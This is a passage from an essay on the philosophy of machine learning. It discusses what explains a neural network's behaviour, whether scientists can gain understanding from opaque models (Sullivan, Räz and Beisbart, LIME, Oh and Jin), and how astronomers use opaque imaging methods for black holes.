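So the apparent malfunction was partly a response to a real regularity. But nobody could have found that regularity just by looking at the photographs, and Ilyas and colleagues needed a trained network to find it.

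The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) adds that some of these patterns may be *artefacts*, which arise from the way a system processes the world. For example, a camera produces lens flare in a photograph, but the flare also carries information about where the light was. People can make good use of an artefact once they understand where it comes from, and may be badly misled if they don't. If Buckner is right, one can't always say whether a pattern belongs to the environment or to the system.

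### Why a network learned something and how it does it

The environment can explain why a network learned a behaviour without explaining how it produces that behaviour. In the two-coin example, the best forecast after two heads is 13/17 for any predictor, but predictors can calculate it in many ways.

A transformer's attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, which isn't how one calculates a belief exactly. A single head raises the chance of coin A from 0.5 to 0.8. If we add the same correction for each of two heads, we get

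0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1,

which is impossible for a probability and well above the right answer of 16/17, or 0.94. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found this kind of sum in transformers trained on the process with three hidden states. After the attention step, the activations formed a different fractal from that of the true beliefs, and the next step turned it into nearly the right one. The data explain the final pattern, but the intermediate one also depends on how attention works.

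Even the final pattern may depend on more than the data. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on data from five parallel hidden processes, each with three possible states. A network could track every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 5·(3 − 1) = 10. Either method would allow perfect predictions. The networks used about 11 dimensions, though some had room for all 242.

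Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately no longer gave the best predictions. The networks still began by tracking them separately, in about ten dimensions, and added more dimensions only later in training. The need to predict well can't explain why they started with the worse method. The researchers attribute this to a bias in how such networks learn.

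Starting weights can matter too. *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* (Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield, 2020) describes simplified networks that learned the properties of plants and animals. Networks with small starting weights developed similar internal states for items with similar properties, while those with large starting weights gave the right answers but had idiosyncratic internal states. Subliminal learning is a more extreme case because it depends heavily on a shared starting point. Simon and colleagues treat data as only one of four ingredients of deep learning, along with the network's design, its task and the learning rule.

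The environment therefore explains a behaviour best when almost any network that did well at the task would behave the same way. This is true of many behaviours, including the coin forecasts and probably many of the scores that a loan system gives to ordinary applicants. The environment explains much less about the score of an applicant unlike anyone in the records, because two systems trained on the same records could score that person very differently. Explaining the difference would require looking at how the two systems were built and trained, or at what happens inside them.

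## Can scientists learn from a model without understanding its insides?

Scientists often want to use a network to explain something other than its own behaviour, such as the weather. *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, by the philosopher Claus Beisbart, describes networks that researchers trained in 2021 to predict temperature and three other variables across the globe. The researchers used almost no knowledge of meteorology, yet the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading physics-based model, and later networks have beaten such models. But if one of these networks correctly predicts a thunderstorm, it isn't obvious that anyone has learned why the storm happened.

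In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan says she thinks *link uncertainty* is the main limit on what scientists can understand from a model. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it is a model of. Many people would instead say that nobody has gained understanding this way because nobody understands the network.

### Coins on a checkerboard

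Her first example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, not a neural network. Schelling wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become racially segregated just because people prefer to have some neighbours of their own race. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours stays if three of them are of its own kind, because 62.5% are then different, but moves if only two are. After enough moves the board becomes segregated, even though the rule allows every coin to stay where it is in a local minority.

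Anyone can follow these rules, but they show only how segregation *could* arise, not why any real city is segregated. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation would need evidence that such preferences affect where people move, and Sullivan says researchers found some limited evidence of this only many years later. If they had found instead that institutional racism caused all segregation, Schelling's model would have explained none of it, however easy it was to understand.

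Sullivan also argues that people can often ignore how a model is implemented. Schelling's model works equally well with coins or on a computer. A climate model might calculate 4!, which is 4·3·2·1. One program could compute this as 4·(3·(2·1)), while another could keep a running product that goes from 1 to 2, 6 and then 24. Scientists can use the climate model to explain the climate without knowing which program it uses.

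She accepts that someone who knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out could hardly use the model to explain anything. But she thinks developers know more than this about their networks. They know how they trained and tested the networks, and they can use heatmaps to check which parts of an image matter.

### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

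| Network | Evidence linking it to its subject | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies skin cancer in photographs | Strong: doctors already know how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma | Why a particular mole may need a biopsy |
| Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records | Partial | Which connections are worth investigating |
| Guesses sexual orientation from photographs of faces | Very weak | Almost nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

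Deep Patient's developers trained it on the records of about 700,000 people and tested its predictions of 78 medical problems. It was more accurate than competing methods, but it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of the tests reveals little. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the development of disease.

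The third network predicted which of two people was gay. Given five photographs of each person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers saw this as support for a theory that exposure to hormones before birth influences both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they acknowledged that the network also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan adds that other research counts against the theory.

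Sullivan concludes that opacity is not what limits understanding, because the three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding. The comparison does show that it matters how much evidence links a model to its subject. But plants that get the same water and different amounts of light also grow differently, which doesn't show that plants can do without water. To test whether opacity matters, we would have to compare an opaque model with a transparent one that is equally well linked to its subject.

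Much of the understanding in the skin-cancer case also comes from dermatology. Sullivan replies that a model remains useful once the link is established, and that the skin-cancer model could draw attention to visual patterns doctors had not noticed. Even if models are only temporary tools, she says, people can use them to learn about the world without first learning more about how they work.

### Do scientists have to understand the network too?

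In a reply to Sullivan, Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart say they think scientists need to understand a model's insides, at least to some degree, to learn from it. They reject her comparison of a neural network to a program that calculates 4!. Anyone can state what that program should calculate and check the result, but nobody can do this for a network that reads handwritten digits. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and no short rule gives the right answer for all of them. Schelling also chose his model's rules, whereas a network's developers don't know in advance what rules it will learn.

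Räz and Beisbart trust heatmaps less than Sullivan does. A heatmap describes how a network responds to small changes in one image, and may be misleading about a similar image. Some widely used heatmap methods also fail basic tests of whether their output depends on what the network has learned.

Their most important argument is that scientists cannot fully separate the link from the workings of the network. Stanford HAI notes in a report on an audit of five skin classifiers that magnified photographs of skin can include ruler markings. If doctors mostly measure the moles that worry them, a network could find many cancers by detecting rulers. Dermatologists would still have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, but the network would not be using that relation.

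Sullivan could call this a case of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart would answer that discovering the problem requires finding out which features the network uses, and that is knowledge about the network. This seems right, but the knowledge required may be modest. A developer could erase the rulers from the photographs and see whether the predictions change, without examining the weights.

### Knowing why and knowing what goes with what

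Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "understanding". *Explanatory* understanding is knowing why something happened. *Objectual* understanding is knowing how the parts of a subject are connected, even if the connections are only correlations. A forecaster who has used a neural network to predict the weather for years might know which conditions usually come before a thunderstorm without knowing why they do.

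Räz and Beisbart accept that an opaque network can provide some objectual understanding, but they deny that it can provide much explanatory understanding unless people understand the network better than they do now. Sullivan says she is concerned with explanation, but some of her examples fit objectual understanding better. For instance, she says Deep Patient explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records. As Räz and Beisbart point out, this explains something about prediction, not about schizophrenia.

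In his later paper, Beisbart sets out what explanatory understanding would take. A scientist must have a correct explanation, have good reason to accept it, and be able to use it to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. He reconstructs a network's prediction as an argument, which for a thunderstorm would be:

1. The input correctly describes the present weather.
2. The weather develops as the network's function says it does.
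3. So there will be a thunderstorm.

The second step doesn't obviously state a law or a cause. A conventional weather model uses equations of fluid flow that its programmers put into it. By contrast, according to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, machine learning models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities. The network might still contain an explanation, but the scientist would have to find it. Beisbart compares the scientist's position to trusting that Berta knows where a party is without knowing where it is oneself.

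Researchers do sometimes find an explanation in a trained model. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with none of these assumptions built in, and it predicted orbits accurately but did not learn the law.

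Scientists can also experiment on a model without examining its insides. Beisbart discusses a machine learning model, not a neural network, that Knüsel and Baumberger used to study the Earth's temperature. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included the effects of human activity. If the model represents the climate accurately, this is evidence that people caused at least part of the warming. That condition matters because nobody can observe the recent climate without human emissions to check what the model predicts for it.

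So opacity need not rule out explanatory understanding if scientists can find out enough about the model to identify and justify an explanation. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner similarly argue that neuroscientists who use opaque networks to make better predictions face no fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding.

### Useful falsehoods

If a network is too complicated to understand directly, people can build a simpler model of it. A method called LIME does this for single decisions. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to those outputs, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original.

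For example, suppose a loan network calculates risk as 20 divided by income in thousands of euros. For an applicant who earns €40,000, LIME would produce something close to

risk = 0.5 − 0.0125·(income − 40).

| Income (thousands of euros) | Network's risk score | Simple model's risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 41 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| 50 | 0.400 | 0.375 |
| 80 | 0.250 | 0.000 |

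Critics call such explanations rationalisations, because the simple model does a different calculation and sometimes gives different answers. Will Fleisher accepts both points but denies that they make the explanations worthless. He compares the explanations to *idealisations*, the deliberate misrepresentations in scientific models. Students who learn Newton's mechanics gain a significant understanding of why objects fall, even though the theory is strictly false. Similarly, the applicant can learn from the formula above that a small raise would help, and roughly how much.

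Fleisher's best example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the classifier relied on snow in the background, which is useful to know even though LIME's model of it was much too simple. The comparison with physics is weaker in one respect, because physicists know fairly well when Newton's mechanics stops being accurate, while someone who sees only LIME's formula can't tell that it fails badly at €80,000. LIME can check how well its model fits nearby inputs, but that doesn't show how well it fits distant ones.

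It might help to compare several explanation methods and see whether they agree. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, recommend this but warn that all the methods could be wrong in the same way. They therefore first require each method to explain closely related cases consistently. Meeting both requirements would make an explanation more likely to be true of the network. But Fleisher was defending explanations of networks, not of the things they classify. The presence of snow explains why the classifier said "wolf", but not what makes an animal a wolf.

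### From the network to the world

Scientists sometimes treat an explanation of an accurate network as a discovery about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference is invalid even if the network is perfectly accurate and the explanation perfectly faithful. In simplified notation, let f be the real process, h the network trained to imitate it, and g an explanation of h.

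- Reliability compares the outputs of h with the outcomes of f.
- Faithfulness compares g with h.

Neither compares how h works with how f works. Suppose a network predicts storms perfectly from a barometer, and an explanation correctly identifies its reliance on falling readings. The barometer still doesn't cause storms, so breaking it wouldn't prevent one. A more detailed explanation, such as an account of the network's circuits, would only add information about the network.

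Oh and Jin conclude that explaining a reliable network can suggest hypotheses about the world but can't establish them. The explanation needs some outside support, such as an existing theory or an experiment that could test it, even to count as a serious hypothesis. They think an explanation with that support can provide objectual understanding.

The argument seems sound, and it partly supports Sullivan, because studying the inside of a network cannot replace evidence about the world. But it also gives explanations of networks a role that she plays down, since scientists may not know which hypothesis to test unless they know what the network relies on. Oh and Jin do not say how much outside evidence would be enough.

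### Black holes and black boxes

Astronomers who photograph black holes have had to answer this question in practice. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to get roughly the resolution of a telescope as wide as the Earth. Because it samples only a small part of the incoming signal, many pictures fit its data. Imaging programs select among them using general assumptions, such as that the picture should be fairly smooth.

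The astronomers checked the pictures by comparing the results of several imaging methods. For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, they sorted the possible pictures into four groups, three of which showed a ring. Overall, the results strongly favoured a ring. The astronomers did not trust the positions of bright spots on the ring, because those positions depended on the method.

To learn about the black hole from the picture, the astronomers compared the picture with simulations of hot, magnetised gas in strong gravity. Doboszewski and Elder argue that opacity caused the most trouble at this step. The astronomers had 11 facts about our galaxy's black hole that a good simulation should reproduce, including its size, its brightness and how quickly it varies. None of their standard simulations reproduced all 11. Six less conventional ones seemed to, but when the astronomers ran them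 for longer, each failed at least one test.

The astronomers couldn't tell whether the physics was incomplete, one of the 11 facts was mismeasured or misapplied, or the numerical methods were inaccurate. Scientists had built these simulations from known physics, without machine learning, yet they couldn't trace the failures to particular assumptions.

Machine learning comes in because the astronomers are falling behind with their data. They published a picture from their 2018 observations only in 2024. Doboszewski and Elder consider three faster or sharper methods:

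| Method | How it works | What can be checked from outside |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | A series of neural networks, each of which improves the previous one's picture | Its pictures, against those from established methods (after adapting it to this telescope) |
| α-DPI | A neural network proposes shapes for the source, and a second step weighs them by how well they fit the data | Its measurements, against existing estimates |
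| PRIMO | Combines patterns learned from 30,720 simulated pictures | Its pictures at ordinary resolution, but not the finer detail it adds |

R2D2 and α-DPI are opaque because they use neural networks. PRIMO's current version does not, but it depends on the simulations, so their faults could affect its pictures. PRIMO has passed some tests, including reconstructing simulated black holes that spun at different rates from the one it had learned from. But its training set relied partly on a mass estimate from the 2019 picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87. So if PRIMO's new picture of that black hole agrees with the 2019 one, the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

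Doboszewski and Elder propose that astronomers can trust an opaque method for familiar tasks if they train it on varied examples, keep track of possible biases, and test it where they already know the answers. For unfamiliar tasks, its results should also agree with those of independent methods. A cosmology model shows why varied examples matter. It learned to estimate the density of matter in the universe from a single simulated galaxy, to within 10% at best, but failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations.

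In a search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope photographs, volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and an opaque classifier trained on their work found 2,487 more candidates. Scientists examined these and confirmed 1,701. Nobody had to know how the classifier worked, but the scientists could not have relied on its output alone, since they left almost a third of the candidates unconfirmed.

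By these standards, astronomers could use opaque networks to monitor the same two black holes at the same resolution. Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make such networks explainable, but they would not yet trust the finer detail in PRIMO's pictures, which nobody can check against another method.

This supports Sullivan's view that scientists can learn from a method they don't understand, at least when they want to know *that* there is a ring or an asteroid. Explaining *why* the gas around our galaxy's black hole varies as it does is harder. Astronomers need the simulations for that, and the link between the simulations and the black hole is uncertain, partly because nobody can tell which of the simulations' assumptions is at fault. Here, as Räz and Beisbart would expect, astronomers will have to understand their model better before they can use it to understand the gas.
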